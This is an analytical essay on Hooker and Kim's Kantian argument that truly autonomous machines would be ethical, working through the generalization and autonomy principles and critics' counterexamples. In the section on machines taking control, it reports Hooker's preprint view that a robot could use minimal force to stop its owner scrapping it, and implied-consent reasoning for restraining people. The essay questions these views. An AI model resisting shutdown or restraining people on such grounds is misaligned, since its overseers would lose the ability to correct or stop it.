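# Hooker and Kim's argument that truly autonomous machines would be ethical

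## What do Hooker and Kim claim, and what do they mean by autonomy?

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim's *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019) is a short article on machine ethics, the study of how machines ought to behave and how to make them do so. Hooker is a professor of operations research and business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, and Kim teaches ethics at its business school. They argue that a truly autonomous machine could not act unethically. They derive this claim from deontology, the family of ethical theories that judge actions by rules or duties and not by results alone, and especially from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant.

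Companies and governments are building self-driving vehicles, robotic caregivers and autonomous weapons, and many people worry that such machines will escape human control and ignore human interests. Hooker and Kim respond to this fear with the example of a caregiver robot that microwaves its owner's cat to prepare dinner. The robot has found its own means to a goal that somebody gave it, and that goal need not be wicked. Hooker and Kim agree that such a machine is dangerous, but they don't consider it autonomous. They call it independent, meaning that it operates without human control or outside constraint, and they propose to remove the danger by making it autonomous as well.

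### Autonomy and independence

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". A being could be a law unto itself because nothing governs it, or it could govern itself by rules that it works out through reasoning. Hooker and Kim think AI researchers have mostly settled for the first reading, and they quote definitions as evidence. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, defined an autonomous agent as a system that senses the environment it is in and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", so as to affect what it senses later. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, reserved the term for agents whose goals are "generated from within rather than adopted from other agents". In their framework, these goals come from the agent's motivations, meaning its desires or preferences. Hooker and Kim also cite a California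 statute that follows the same pattern, defining a vehicle as autonomous if it can drive without a human operator's active control or monitoring.

The grouping is a little unfair to the two definitions. Franklin and Graesser count goals built in by a designer as part of a program's "own agenda", and they accept that a thermostat and a bacterium both meet their definition, so having an agenda in this sense need not be worrying. In a later chapter, *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Steve Munroe distinguish two ideas that Hooker and Kim treat as one. The first is independence, which comes in degrees, and the second is the ability to generate one's own goals, which an agent either has or lacks. They define autonomy as the second, and add that an agent does not lose it by depending on others for help with a particular goal.

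Hooker and Kim's complaint still holds after this correction, because neither definition includes a test of an agent's goals or its reasons for pursuing them. Luck and d'Inverno's own example of a motivation is greed, which may generate the goal of robbing a bank, and by their definition the greedy robber is as autonomous as anyone else. More recent usage has the same gap. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) quotes the AI company Anthropic's definition of agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and keep control over how they accomplish tasks. This definition does not require the models' decisions to make sense.

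Hooker and Kim argue that an autonomous choice must have a rational basis. They imagine a young student who answers "5" when a teacher asks for the sum of 2 + 2 and boasts that this is his autonomous choice. The teacher points out that two baskets of two oranges contain four oranges, but the boy still refuses to compromise what he calls his autonomy. A second student says that it is ethical to harm the innocent, and also calls this her autonomous choice. Hooker and Kim say that both students are confused about what the word means, because their choices lack a rational basis.

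The comparison alone proves little, because nearly everyone grants that arithmetic binds any reasoner, while it is disputed whether ethics binds in the same way. Hooker and Kim notice that AI textbooks come close to making the point about arithmetic. Michael Wooldridge remarks in his book on multiagent systems that he could not choose to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig warn that an agent that graded its own performance could become perfectly rational by deluding itself. In Hooker and Kim's reading, all three then leave the point undeveloped and settle for treating autonomy as independence.

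### Two explanations of one piece of behaviour

Hooker and Kim begin their account of a rational basis with the idea of an action. They count behaviour as an action if it can be explained in two ways. The first explanation is causal, based on biology in an animal or, in a machine, on the circuitry that runs an algorithm or a neural network. For the second, it must be reasonable to explain the behaviour as the result of deliberation in which the agent gave reasons for it. An agent is a being capable of action, and autonomy is the capacity for behaviour that can be explained in both ways.

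A mosquito's bite has only a causal explanation, in chemistry and biology. It would be silly to suppose that the mosquito noticed its hunger, considered where it might find blood and decided to fly there. Human beings also do things that are not actions. A hiccup has gastric causes, but nobody hiccups for a reason. If someone with hiccups holds their breath, that has neurological causes too, no doubt complicated ones, but the person also has reasons for doing it. Hiccups are annoying, and people often say that holding one's breath stops them, which may be true, so the person decides to try it.

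The reasons can be bad ones, but it must be reasonable to attribute them to the agent, and they must be coherent enough to explain what the agent did. Hooker and Kim say they can even include irrational feelings. A driver who once had a serious accident on a bridge may avoid it because crossing makes her nervous and nervousness is unpleasant. Her avoidance is an action even if the bridge is perfectly safe. If she avoids the bridge without any such thought, the memory of the accident is merely a cause of her behavior.

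A mosquito is an autonomous agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition, because it senses its surroundings and pursues its evolved drives, but Hooker and Kim do not consider it an agent at all.

The account also addresses determinism, the view that prior causes fix everything that happens. If physical causes fix what people do, they fix people's reasoning too, and free choice begins to look like an illusion. Hooker and Kim do not dispute the science, and they cite a 2008 experiment by Soon and colleagues, who used a brain scanner to detect changes a few seconds before people decided to take an action such as moving a finger. They reply that explaining an action by its reasons and explaining it by its causes are compatible. The held breath has a full set of neurological causes, and the person also held it to stop the hiccups.

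The same goes for machines. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Hooker (2018) imagines an owner who knows a household robot's programming so well that, given enough time and computing power, he could deduce everything it will do. When the owner asks why it hasn't washed the dishes, the robot answers that its joints have begun to rust and its mechanic has advised it to avoid water until it can get a rustproof coating. Hooker holds that if the owner can routinely deal with the robot in this way, he can rationally regard it as an agent, however predictable it is. He contrasts this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a machine would become a candidate for agency only when its behaviour became too complex to explain mechanically.

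Hooker says the account "sidesteps" the problem of determinism. He accepts the consequence that agents may not be responsible for what they do, if responsibility implies that they could have chosen otherwise.

Hooker and Kim treat all of this as a premise. They say they cannot give a full argument for it in the article, and they invite readers to accept it and see what follows. They also concede that it may not fully resolve the conflict between freedom and determinism, and refer to a critique by the philosopher Dana Nelkin. For their purposes they need only a criterion that separates actions from mere behaviour and agents from everything else. That is reasonable in a short article, but it makes the conclusion conditional on the premise. The article offers no argument against the view that talk of a machine's reasons is a convenient shorthand for its mechanism.

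### The argument in four steps

With the account of action in place, the core argument is brief:

1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. An agent's reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are nothing more than necessary conditions for the coherence of an agent's reasons.
4. Therefore autonomous actions cannot be unethical.

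Hooker and Kim write "if" in the first step, where the list above has "only if". The argument needs "only if", and they presumably intend it, since they are giving a definition. Unethical behaviour violates an ethical principle, so the reasons behind it are incoherent (step 3). Incoherent reasons don't explain behaviour (step 2), and behaviour that no reasons explain is not autonomous action (step 1).

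The argument is valid, so its premises are what need examining. Step 1 is a definition. Step 2 has some plausibility, because contradictory reasons don't explain why someone did one thing and not its opposite. Step 3 matters most, because it turns a point about explanation into a point about right and wrong. It relies on what Hooker and Kim call the universality of reason, the premise that reasons which justify an action for one agent justify it for every agent to whom they apply. From this they derive a principle of respecting other agents' autonomy and a generalization principle, under which an agent's reasons must still hold if everyone with those reasons acts the same way. A sceptic will ask whether "coherent" means the same in step 3 as in step 2, since the example of the held breath required so little coherence.

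Hooker and Kim accept an odd consequence of their conclusion, which is that a theft committed for incoherent reasons is, like a hiccup, not an action at all. Hooker writes in the preprint that one way to solve the problem of which actions are ethical is to "define it out of existence" by viewing every action as ethical. The thesis is therefore a claim about which machines deserve to be called "autonomous", rather than a forecast of how powerful machines will behave. It bears on safety only if people can build machines that deserve the name.

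### Where the ideas come from

The closest precedent for Hooker and Kim's thesis is Kant's claim in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) that "a free will and a will under moral laws are identical". Kant reasons that a free will cannot be lawless. If nothing outside the will supplies its law, the will must give itself the law, which is what he means by autonomy. He insists that this must hold for all rational beings, not only humans, which makes it possible to apply the idea to machines.

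Kant also saw that his argument might be circular, since he seemed to derive morality from freedom after crediting people with freedom because they are subject to morality. He answered that a person can consider himself from two standpoints. As part of the world of the senses he falls under laws of nature, and as an intelligence he belongs to a second world and falls under laws of reason. In the passage that Hooker and Kim quote, Kant calls this second world "only a standpoint" that reason has to take in order to think of itself as practical, that is, as acting. Hooker and Kim keep the standpoint without the second world. Like Kant, they don't try to prove that freedom is real. Kant thought it enough that a rational being cannot act except under the idea of its own freedom, and that this spared him the burden of proving more.

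Each of the modern sources contributes part of this account. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), tied intentional action to the kind of "Why?" question that asks for an agent's reasons. Donald Davidson, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), analysed how a reason explains an action, but he concluded that reasons are causes, whereas Hooker and Kim distinguish the two. Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) contrasts a person's inside view of what they are doing with the outside view of that person as part of nature. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), located obligation in the standpoint of someone who must decide whether an impulse is a reason to act. Akeel Bilgrami's *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006) links agency to that engaged, first-person point of view, as opposed to the detached one from which people predict behaviour.

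Hooker and Kim base their generalization principle on Onora O'Neill's reconstruction of Kant's universalizing argument. Hers is the most prominent contemporary interpretation of Kantian reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Account of Reason*. Hooker and Kim's notion of autonomy also resembles an idea from Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who in 1996 proposed the word "orthonomy", or right rule, for self-government that responds to reasons. Hooker and Kim call their own notion "somewhat similar" but leave a detailed comparison for elsewhere. The difference is partly one of vocabulary, since Pettit and Smith wanted to replace the ideal of autonomy, whereas Hooker and Kim want to keep the word and correct its meaning. *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, a reply to Pettit and Smith, defends much the same choice as Hooker and Kim's, on the ground that governing oneself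 always depends on a capacity to govern well.

### The sequence of papers

The article is one of several in which Hooker and Kim develop the same ideas, and the role of the machine changes between them. Their 2018 conference paper, *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, already included the two explanations of action and the generalization principle, written out in formal logic. But there they treated the human programmer, rather than the machine, as the agent in the full sense, and they asked which rules a programmer could rightly put into a machine. In October 2018 they wrote *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* with Thomas Donaldson of the University of Pennsylvania (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018). That paper is about value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In it they asked which kinds of alignment avoid the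 "naturalistic fallacy" of inferring what ought to be from what is.

The December 2018 preprint, whose title page names only Hooker, treats the machine as the agent and is the boldest of the papers. Hooker argues that it would be unethical for an owner to throw out an autonomous household robot just because they wanted a new one, and that ethics would do better without the notion of responsibility. Hooker and Kim make neither argument in the 2019 article, where they instead discuss definitions from AI research and the wording of laws and technical standards.

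In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) proposed using ethical principles to generate a test for each rule in an AI system, and observation of the world, including machine learning, to settle whether the rule passes. When they discuss a self-driving ambulance, the agent is again a human, the designer of the ambulance's software. They also adopted a stricter account of reasons, as considerations that an agent "consciously" makes to justify a choice. In 2019 it had been enough that one could reasonably attribute the reasons to the agent, which is an easier standard for a machine to meet. They said they were not trying to convince readers that deontology is superior to its rivals.

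The idea that a machine could itself be the ethical agent appears only in the preprint and the 2019 article. Even there, Hooker and Kim state that nothing in their essay implies that autonomous machines "can or should be developed". They claim that if people do try to develop them, they can make the machines ethical by making them truly autonomous, and not just independent of human control. Until then, the ethical principles apply to the people who design machines. Hooker and Kim expect readers to object that this offers no engineering solution, and they reply that the first step is a better concept of autonomy.

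## How does the generalization principle tell right from wrong?

Hooker and Kim derive the generalization principle from the universality of reason, and their main example is a lie of convenience. Suppose someone lies simply because deceiving people is convenient. Universality means that if convenience justifies her lie, it justifies lying for anyone else who finds deception convenient. In deciding to lie, she therefore decides that everyone should lie in those circumstances. But if she is rational, she must also believe that if everyone did so, the lies would deceive no one. Her reason for lying would then no longer justify it. Hooker and Kim conclude that she is both adopting a policy and not adopting it, and that such self-contradictory reasons can't explain what she did.

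The generalization principle tests whether a liar's reasons for lying would still hold if everyone who had those reasons acted on them. It does not predict that they will. One convenient lie does not cause widespread lying, and the liar may be right to expect most people to go on telling the truth. It also does not matter whether she would enjoy living among liars. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, describes the idea that her enjoyment matters as a common misreading of Kant, which turns his test into a version of the Golden Rule.

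The derivation moves quickly from "these reasons would justify anyone" to "I am deciding that everyone should act on them", and a critic can accept the first claim without accepting the second. A chess player can grant that her opponent has good reason to attack her king without making the attack her own policy. In *Doing Ethics with Our Brains*, a companion essay to his 2018 book on workplace ethics, Hooker concedes that he would have to say more to justify the principle fully. He treats the universality of reason as a working hypothesis and says science relies on it too.

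Parfit (2006) raised a related objection to Kant's own derivation in *Kant's arguments for his formula of universal law*. He argued that Kant confused the requirement that a moral law must apply to people whatever they desire with the requirement that it may constrain only the structure of their principles. Hooker and Kim argue differently, but they too restrict ethics to matters of form by reducing it to the coherence of reasons, and that restriction needs its own defence.

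### The formula and the stolen watch

Kim and colleagues stated the principle in symbols, most of them borrowed from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. An action plan C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a) is generalizable if and only if:

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is the agent whose plan is under test, and x stands for any agent at all.
- C(a) says that all of a's reasons apply, and A(a) says that a takes the action.
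- ⇒ₐ says that a regards the reasons as justifying the action. It does not mean logical entailment, and the subscript shows whose judgement it is.
- ∀x means "for every x", so ∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) says that every agent has this same plan.
- ∧ means "and".
- P(S) says that it is physically possible for the statement S to be true.
- ◇ₐS says that a can rationally believe S. It is short for ¬□ₐ¬S, where ¬ means "not" and □ₐ marks what rationality requires a to believe. An agent can rationally believe whatever rationality does not require it to deny.

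The agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could have the same plan while the agent's own reasons still apply and the agent still acts on them.

Their worked example is a theft. Someone sees watches on open display in a shop and takes one, for two reasons:

- C₁(a): a would like to possess an item on display in a shop.
- C₂(a): a can get away with stealing the item.
- A₁(a): a will steal the item.

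The plan is (C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a)) ⇒ₐ A₁(a), and putting it into the formula gives a test proposition:

◇ₐP(∀x((C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x)) ⇒ₓ A₁(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a))

In the first part, everyone steals from shops when they want something and can get away with it. The second part, C₁(a), can still hold, because the thief still wants a watch. The third part, C₂(a), fails because if everyone stole this way, the shop would put its watches under glass and install a security system, and the thief could no longer get away with it. The thief can't rationally believe that all the parts could be true together, so the plan is not generalizable and the theft is unethical.

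The test comes from ethics, but whether a plan passes it depends on facts about the world. Kim and colleagues suggest that one could gather evidence by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft.

The symbol P is ambiguous here. No law of nature compels shopkeepers to protect their stock, so it is physically possible for everyone to steal while shops do nothing. Read literally, the formula would permit the theft. It forbids the theft only if "possible" means something like "possible given how people are known to behave". Yet elsewhere in the same paper, Kim and colleagues rely on the literal reading. They allow a driver to brake hard in front of a closely following car because the two might not collide, "even if this is improbable". The formula's verdicts therefore depend on how unlikely something must be to count as impossible, and the paper doesn't set a threshold.

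Hooker also applies the principle to cheating in an exam. He supposes that a student cheats because she can get away with it, she wants a good job, and a good grade will help her get one. If everyone with these reasons cheated, either the school would crack down or grades would become meaningless. Her plan would fail either way, because she could no longer get away with cheating or a good grade would no longer help her get a job.

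### Why the lie about Anne Frank passes

Hooker and Kim argue that the generalization principle permits some lies. When the Nazi police came to the Amsterdam building where Anne Frank and her family were hiding, people who worked there said they did not know where the family was. A principle that condemned this lie would be hard to accept. Hooker and Kim say the generalization principle allows it because the employees' reason for lying was to avoid tipping off the police. If everyone with that reason lied, the police might stop believing such answers, but they still would not learn where the family was.

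The lie of convenience fails the test because it works only if somebody believes it, whereas the employees needed only to reveal nothing. This difference shows that the principle is more flexible than a rule against lying, but it also makes the verdict sensitive to small changes in the story. If the employees had said that the family had fled to Switzerland, to send the police away, they would have needed the police to believe them, and the lie would fail the test if police everywhere had learned to distrust such stories.

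The reasoning also doesn't depend on whether the people in hiding are innocent. A gang member who falsely tells detectives that he doesn't know where a murderer is hiding has the same kind of reason for lying, and his lie would serve its purpose just as well if everyone in his position told it. If his lie is wrong, we need some other principle to explain why.

These examples also show what sort of contradiction violates the principle. Scholars of Kant disagree about what sort counts, and Olson sets out three readings. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the action is inconceivable in a world where everyone acts on that maxim. False promises, for instance, couldn't exist in a world where false promising had destroyed the practice of promising. On the teleological reading, a maxim fails if it conflicts with purposes that rational agents have by nature. On the practical reading, which Korsgaard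 and O'Neill favour, it fails if the action would no longer achieve the agent's own purpose. Singh (2022), who wrote software to apply the practical reading, summarises it in *Automated Kantian Ethics* as a ban on any maxim that "is not effective" when universalized.

Hooker and Kim call the liar's contradiction "logical", but their test works much like a test for practical contradiction. Theft is still conceivable in a world of locked display cases, but the thief can no longer get away with it.

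### How broadly to state the reasons

Since the test applies to reasons, its result depends on how one describes them. Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance whose designer wants it to use its siren and lights on non-emergency trips to save time. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would start to ignore them and the siren would save no time, so the plan fails the test. Suppose the designer instead writes a long list of instructions, each covering one pair of locations, one hour of the day and one route. Any single instruction applies so rarely that other drivers would never notice, even if every ambulance followed it. Each instruction therefore passes the test, but together they produce the same behavior as the general rule.

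Hooker and Kim avoid this problem by testing the designer's real reason, which is to move patients faster. The detailed instructions only apply that aim to particular streets and hours. In their 2018 conference paper, Hooker and Kim had already made this a formal requirement. An action plan must be "maximal", meaning as general as it can be while still describing the agent's reasoning correctly. The reasons must also be jointly sufficient, so that the agent has decided to act whenever they all apply, and each must be necessary.

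Hooker and Kim give the example of a human ambulance driver who turns on the siren because heavy traffic will make him late for an appointment with his boss. To find his real reason, they ask what he would do if he were late to collect his children from day care. If he would use the siren then too, the boss and the traffic are incidental, and his actual plan is to use the siren whenever it is really important to be on time. This more general plan fails because if all ambulance drivers acted on it, the city would start monitoring them and he could not get away with it.

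This deals with disguised reasons, provided that somebody can find out the real ones. The 2018 paper leaves people to identify the maximal plans, and says that the method calls on human judgement "only in matters of fact". What an agent would have done in other circumstances may be a matter of fact, but it is hard to establish. The ambulance driver may not know what he would have done, and he has a motive to get it wrong. An inspector could run the ambulance's software on many combinations of place and time, and would soon notice that the siren always came on when it saved time. But more than one set of reasons can fit that pattern, and the inspector would still have to choose between them.

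Other Kantians know this problem well. Olson cites O'Neill and Barbara Herman on how hard it is to automate the choice of a description. His own system leaves conditions out of maxims so that nobody can tailor a maxim to get the verdict they want.

Maximality also does not solve the problem of reasons that are narrow but sincere. Kim and colleagues write the thief's plan in terms of "an item" because, they say, the fact that it is a watch is irrelevant to his justification. It would be relevant for a collector who wanted to steal one particular watch, the last of its series, and nothing else. If everyone who wanted that watch as he does stole it when they could, shops in general would not notice, and this shop would have no reason to lock its cases until the watch was gone. The collector's most general honest plan therefore seems to pass, although he has stolen a watch just as the first thief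 did.

### What the test lets through

Killing is a harder case. In *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, Kleingeld (2018) says that one of the most important difficulties for Kant's formula is that it apparently can't show that killing for convenience is always wrong. She reports that Kantians have responded by giving the formula less emphasis or adding other principles when they discuss murder.

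The practical reading can rule out some killings. Olson argues that murdering someone for money would be pointless if everyone did it, since somebody else would soon murder the killer for the same money. Korsgaard made a similar argument about killing a rival to get his job. *About the Groundwork*, a commentary on Kant, objects that jobs exist only by convention, so her example relies on a convention even though it was supposed to involve a purely natural act. It maintains that a maxim of killing anyone who has a natural object one wants produces neither a logical nor a practical contradiction. Olson's reasoning might still apply if the killer hopes to keep the object.

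The generalization principle does not condemn a killing from hatred if the killer doesn't care about going to prison. Let C(a) be that a hates someone and is able to kill that person, and let A(a) be the killing. If everyone killed the people they hated, a's enemy would still die, and a's purpose would then be achieved. The killer might not live long in such a world, but the formula doesn't require that. If the killer's reasons include getting away with it, the plan fails for the same reason as the theft, because universal killing would bring a crackdown.

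The same gap appears in a less violent case. In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, a critique of Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's work, McDonald (2022) considers a plan to ignore other people in need. A society in which nobody helped anybody would be awful, but it is possible, as Kant himself said. A person who refuses to help because helping is a nuisance would still find it a nuisance in that society and could still refuse, so the plan satisfies the generalization principle.

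Kant had a second test for cases such as refusing to help others. Korsgaard's essay on the formula explains that he thought universalizing a maxim could produce a contradiction in two ways. One can't even conceive of some maxims as universal laws. Others are conceivable as laws, but one can't will them to be laws without contradicting oneself, and Korsgaard stresses that this is not a matter of personal taste. Refusing to help is of the second kind. Anyone who has goals will sometimes need other people's help to reach them, so a rational agent can't consistently will a world in which nobody helps. McDonald, following O'Neill, calls the two failures "conceptual inconsistency" and "volitional inconsistency", and objects that Kim and colleagues test only for the first. The second test is also needed for murder, since Kleingeld says that the maxim of killing for convenience produces a contradiction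 only in the will.

McDonald connects this to Hegel's old complaint that Kant's universal law test is an "empty formalism", with too little content to settle what people ought to do. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, raised a similar worry about machines, suggesting that a consistency test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims unless designers added "buttressing" rules. McDonald also reports Powers's point that Kant himself seems to have relied on such additions. Kant's argument against suicide from self-love, for example, assumes that the purpose of self-love is to further life. Powers doubts that a machine could easily use such principles, because they hold in general but allow exceptions. Even Kant might permit a person to give up their life to save people they love.

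The charge of emptiness is too strong against Hooker and Kim's version, which condemns theft, cheating and the misuse of sirens using only the agent's own reasons and facts about how other people would react. It does not assume that property or honest grading is good. McDonald does show that the principle is incomplete, and Kim and colleagues accept this. They present it as one of several necessary conditions of ethical conduct and do not claim that their list is exhaustive. They rule out murder with the principle of respecting autonomy, which forbids plans that interfere with other agents' plans.

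Whether refusing help is wrong would depend mainly on a third principle, which appears in the 2018 and 2021 papers. It requires agents to choose, among the actions that the other principles allow, one that they can rationally believe will produce the most benefit overall. The 2019 article on autonomous machines does not include that principle. In discussing what people owe to robots, Hooker also doubts that duties to promote benefit follow from agency alone, and he says that machines owe people "similar duties". A machine that is autonomous in the 2019 article's sense might therefore be honest with people and not interfere with their plans, yet have no duty to help them.

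### What the test wrongly forbids

Adding principles can't help when the generalization principle rules out an action that is acceptable. Suppose someone goes to the shops at eight in the morning to avoid the crowds. Let C₁(a) be that a wants to shop in peace, C₂(a) that the shops are quiet at eight, and A(a) that a goes at eight. If everyone who wanted to shop in peace went at eight, the shops would be full then, and C₂(a) would be false. The plan fails at the same point as the theft of the watch, because its success depends on other people not doing the same, even though nobody thinks that shopping early is wrong.

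Hooker and Kim could answer this objection in two ways. They could say that few people dislike crowds enough to get up early, so the shops would stay quiet even if all of those people came. That may be true, but the ethics of early shopping would then depend on how many people share a taste, and the plan would become wrong in a town full of early risers. Or they could apply the maximality rule and restate the plan as going whenever the shops are least busy. If everyone did that, customers would spread out over the day, and each might find the shops tolerably quiet. This seems closer to what such a shopper intends, but it fails for someone who can only shop before work, whose reasons do concern the early morning.

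Hooker's remarks on method leave little room for a third reply. In the opening chapters of *Taking Ethics Seriously* (2018), he says that his framework doesn't let people "turn a crank and get the right answer", and that it sets requirements which any valid ethical argument must satisfy. He adds that people must stick with the principles even when they dislike the outcome. Such a requirement can be incomplete without being false, which is why the reply about necessary conditions works against McDonald. But if generalizability is necessary for an action to be ethical, then an early shopper whose plan fails the generalization test has acted unethically, however many other principles the plan satisfies. On Hooker and Kim's account of action, the shopper has not even acted, because reasons that fail the test can't explain behaviour. Yet the shopper's reason for going at eight, that the shops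 are quiet then, does explain the trip.

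## Could an autonomous machine still do wrong or take control?

Hooker and Kim rely on a second principle, respect for the autonomy of other agents, to protect against machines that seize power. They write that this principle ensures that autonomous machines "will not take over or otherwise oppress us in unethical ways". In the preprint, Hooker goes further and holds that such machines would not oppress people even if people were less intelligent.

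The argument for the principle, like the argument against lying, starts from the universality of reason. Suppose a machine overrides someone's plans for certain reasons. That person could conceivably have the same reasons for overriding the machine's plans, and reasons that justify one override justify the other. The machine is therefore endorsing the violation of its own autonomy in that case. Hooker and Kim call this a contradiction, because the machine is deciding not to do what it decides to do. The argument applies even to a machine too powerful for any human to override, because one can conceive of a human who could.

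It is less clear that the machine contradicts itself. It could accept that a person with the same reasons would be justified in overriding it, and still carry out its own plan while nobody has those reasons. In their 2018 conference paper, Hooker and Kim argue instead that every agent legislates for all agents, so its plans must belong to a set of rules that all of them could follow without interfering with one another. This argument doesn't need the imagined reversal of roles, but it relies on the same disputed step as the generalization principle, from "these reasons would justify anyone" to "I am deciding for everyone".

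### Plans, consent and interference

The principle forbids an agent to choose an action plan if it would be irrational for the agent to deny that the plan interferes with another agent's action plan. Because action plans are if-then rules, the principle allows some coercion. In Hooker and Kim's example, you plan to cross the street if you want to catch a bus, the stop is on the other side and no cars are coming. You step out without noticing a car, and your robot companion shouts a warning and then pulls you back. The robot hasn't interfered with your plan, because you planned to cross only if no cars were coming. If it pulled you back from an empty street, it would violate your autonomy.

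Kim and colleagues put this condition into the notation that they use for the generalization principle. Let agent a have reasons C(a) for action A(a), and let agent b have reasons C′(b) for action A′(b). The two plans are consistent when:

◇ₐP(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬□ₐP(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

Here ∨ means "or". Either a can rationally believe that both actions could happen, or a can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could never apply together. The first condition fails because you can't cross the street while the robot is pulling you off it. The second holds because your reasons include the absence of cars and the robot's include the presence of one. If you had seen the car and decided to run across anyway, your plan would not depend on the road being clear, and the rescue would violate your autonomy. The robot therefore has to know what you were planning as well as what is on the road.

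The principle protects plans, not wishes. In another of Hooker and Kim's examples, a nursing home patient refuses the medication a robot offers her and doesn't want the robot to tell the staff. The robot may tell them anyway, because her wish for secrecy is not a plan. The answer changes if she has a coherent plan to go out, but missing the medication will leave her disoriented and the staff keep disoriented patients indoors. The robot's report would then interfere with her plan, unless she agreed to such reports when she entered the home.

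That exception comes from the principle of informed consent. Interference doesn't violate an agent's autonomy if the agent gave informed consent to the possibility of it and giving that consent was itself a coherent action plan. For example, a patient who signs a release before surgery changes her plan to travel next month into a plan to travel if there are no complications. The 2018 paper adds that the person must have realistic alternatives and must understand what she is agreeing to, which may take a conversation and not just "a sheaf of papers to sign".

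Finally, under the interference principle, coercion does not compromise autonomy if it prevents only unethical behaviour, because unethical behaviour is not an exercise of agency. Your robot may therefore grab your arm as you try to steal someone's phone. But Hooker and Kim say the robot would violate your autonomy if it locked you in a closet to stop you writing false numbers on your tax form. Tax evasion is unethical, but being locked in the closet would also prevent you from doing many ethical things.

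### Who judges the behaviour?

The limit restricts how much a machine may prevent, but the machine still has to judge which behaviour is unethical. If it judges by the generalization principle, it will repeat that principle's mistakes. The shopper who goes out at eight to avoid the crowds fails the generalization test, so a robot that stopped her only from going at eight would not violate her autonomy. The robot might still break some other principle, as Hooker and Kim say of coercion in general, but the principle meant to prevent oppression would not protect her.

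In the preprint, Hooker loosens the limit with a principle of implied consent. He says he may tie up a burglar who is wrecking his house if he is rationally constrained to believe that the burglar would restrain him to an equal degree if their roles were reversed, because the burglar has then in effect already consented. Hooker wants to allow for cases like prison, where preventing crime also prevents many ethical actions. But people intend to restrain destructive machines too, and Hooker discusses locking a robot in a closet because it destroys the furniture. A machine that thought people were being destructive could claim that they had implicitly consented to similar treatment.

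The same difficulty arises when people try to switch a machine off. Hooker thinks people would have to respect autonomous machines' autonomy, so an owner who tried to scrap a working one would be acting unethically, and the machine could use minimal force to stop him. Hooker expects a fully autonomous robot to consent to being powered down for repair, since it can't carry out its duties otherwise. But this doesn't help if the robot and its owner disagree about whether it is defective, which is when the owner would most need to be able to switch it off.

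### McDonald's counterexamples

McDonald argues that the autonomy principle forbids too much in some cases and too little in others. He criticizes the 2018 and 2021 papers, which include the utilitarian principle. Under that principle, an agent considers only the actions that pass the other two tests and chooses one that it can rationally believe will produce the most utility. Utility here means whatever the agent values as an end in itself, such as happiness.

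In his example of forbidding too much, two guests at a party want the last slice of brie, and whoever reaches the table first takes it. Their plans conflict, but neither guest has done anything wrong.

Conditional plans seem to resolve this. Suppose each guest plans to eat the slice of brie if they want it and it is on the plate. Both guests' reasons can apply at once, and they can't both eat the slice, so the plans conflict under the formula. But guests don't usually plan to eat food that somebody else has already taken. Suppose instead that each plans to take the slice if they get there first. They can't both get there first, so their reasons can't both apply and the plans are consistent.

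The same answer would excuse grabbing the pedestrian. One could say that she plans to cross the street if nobody grabs her arm, so anyone who grabs it doesn't interfere with her plan. We need to explain why a guest's plan allows for other guests taking the food, while a pedestrian's plan doesn't allow for strangers grabbing her. The natural explanation is that guests are entitled to take the food and strangers aren't entitled to grab pedestrians. But then we need to know what people are entitled to before we can apply the principle. The 2018 paper doesn't analyse interference and assumes that the idea is clear enough in practice. But if a machine bought up a region's farmland or electricity before people could, it would be unclear whether it was more like the guest who got to the table first or the stranger who grabs the pedestrian.

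McDonald's other examples concern people who consent to mistreatment. For instance, selling someone into slavery doesn't violate the autonomy principle if being sold is part of that person's own plan. Hooker and Kim could reply that people who sell themselves rarely have realistic alternatives, or that the consent isn't a coherent plan. The first reply is often but not always true, and the second needs an argument that they don't give.

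In McDonald's "Lock" case, buyers of an autonomous vehicle accept terms under which it stays locked unless they are about to do whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. McDonald says the arrangement passes all three tests, yet it traps people in their cars. He is too quick to assume that it maximizes utility, because trapped people are miserable and get little done. But the 2019 article has no utilitarian principle, so the case is harder to dismiss under that version. The vehicle does what the robot did with the closet, and the buyer's signature is enough to make this acceptable, provided that the buyer understood the terms and could have bought another car.

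The "Veer" example seems weaker. In it, everyone in a future society agrees that a vehicle facing an unavoidable crash may swerve towards a pedestrian, or towards a group with fewer people than the vehicle is carrying. McDonald objects that this treats the pedestrians merely as a means of saving the passengers. But swerving would save the passengers just as well if the pavement were empty, so the vehicle doesn't use the pedestrians to save them. The policy could still be wrong for some other reason.

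McDonald's remedy is Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating any person, including oneself, merely as a means. It would rule out selling oneself into slavery, and it also creates a duty to further other people's ends. Kim and colleagues trace their autonomy principle to the same formula, but they turn it into a test of whether plans are consistent with each other, and so lose the idea that it is wrong to agree to some things. McDonald admits that his remedy is hard to give to a machine, which would have to recognise persons and distinguish treating them as a means from treating them merely as a means.

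### Two meanings of "coherent"

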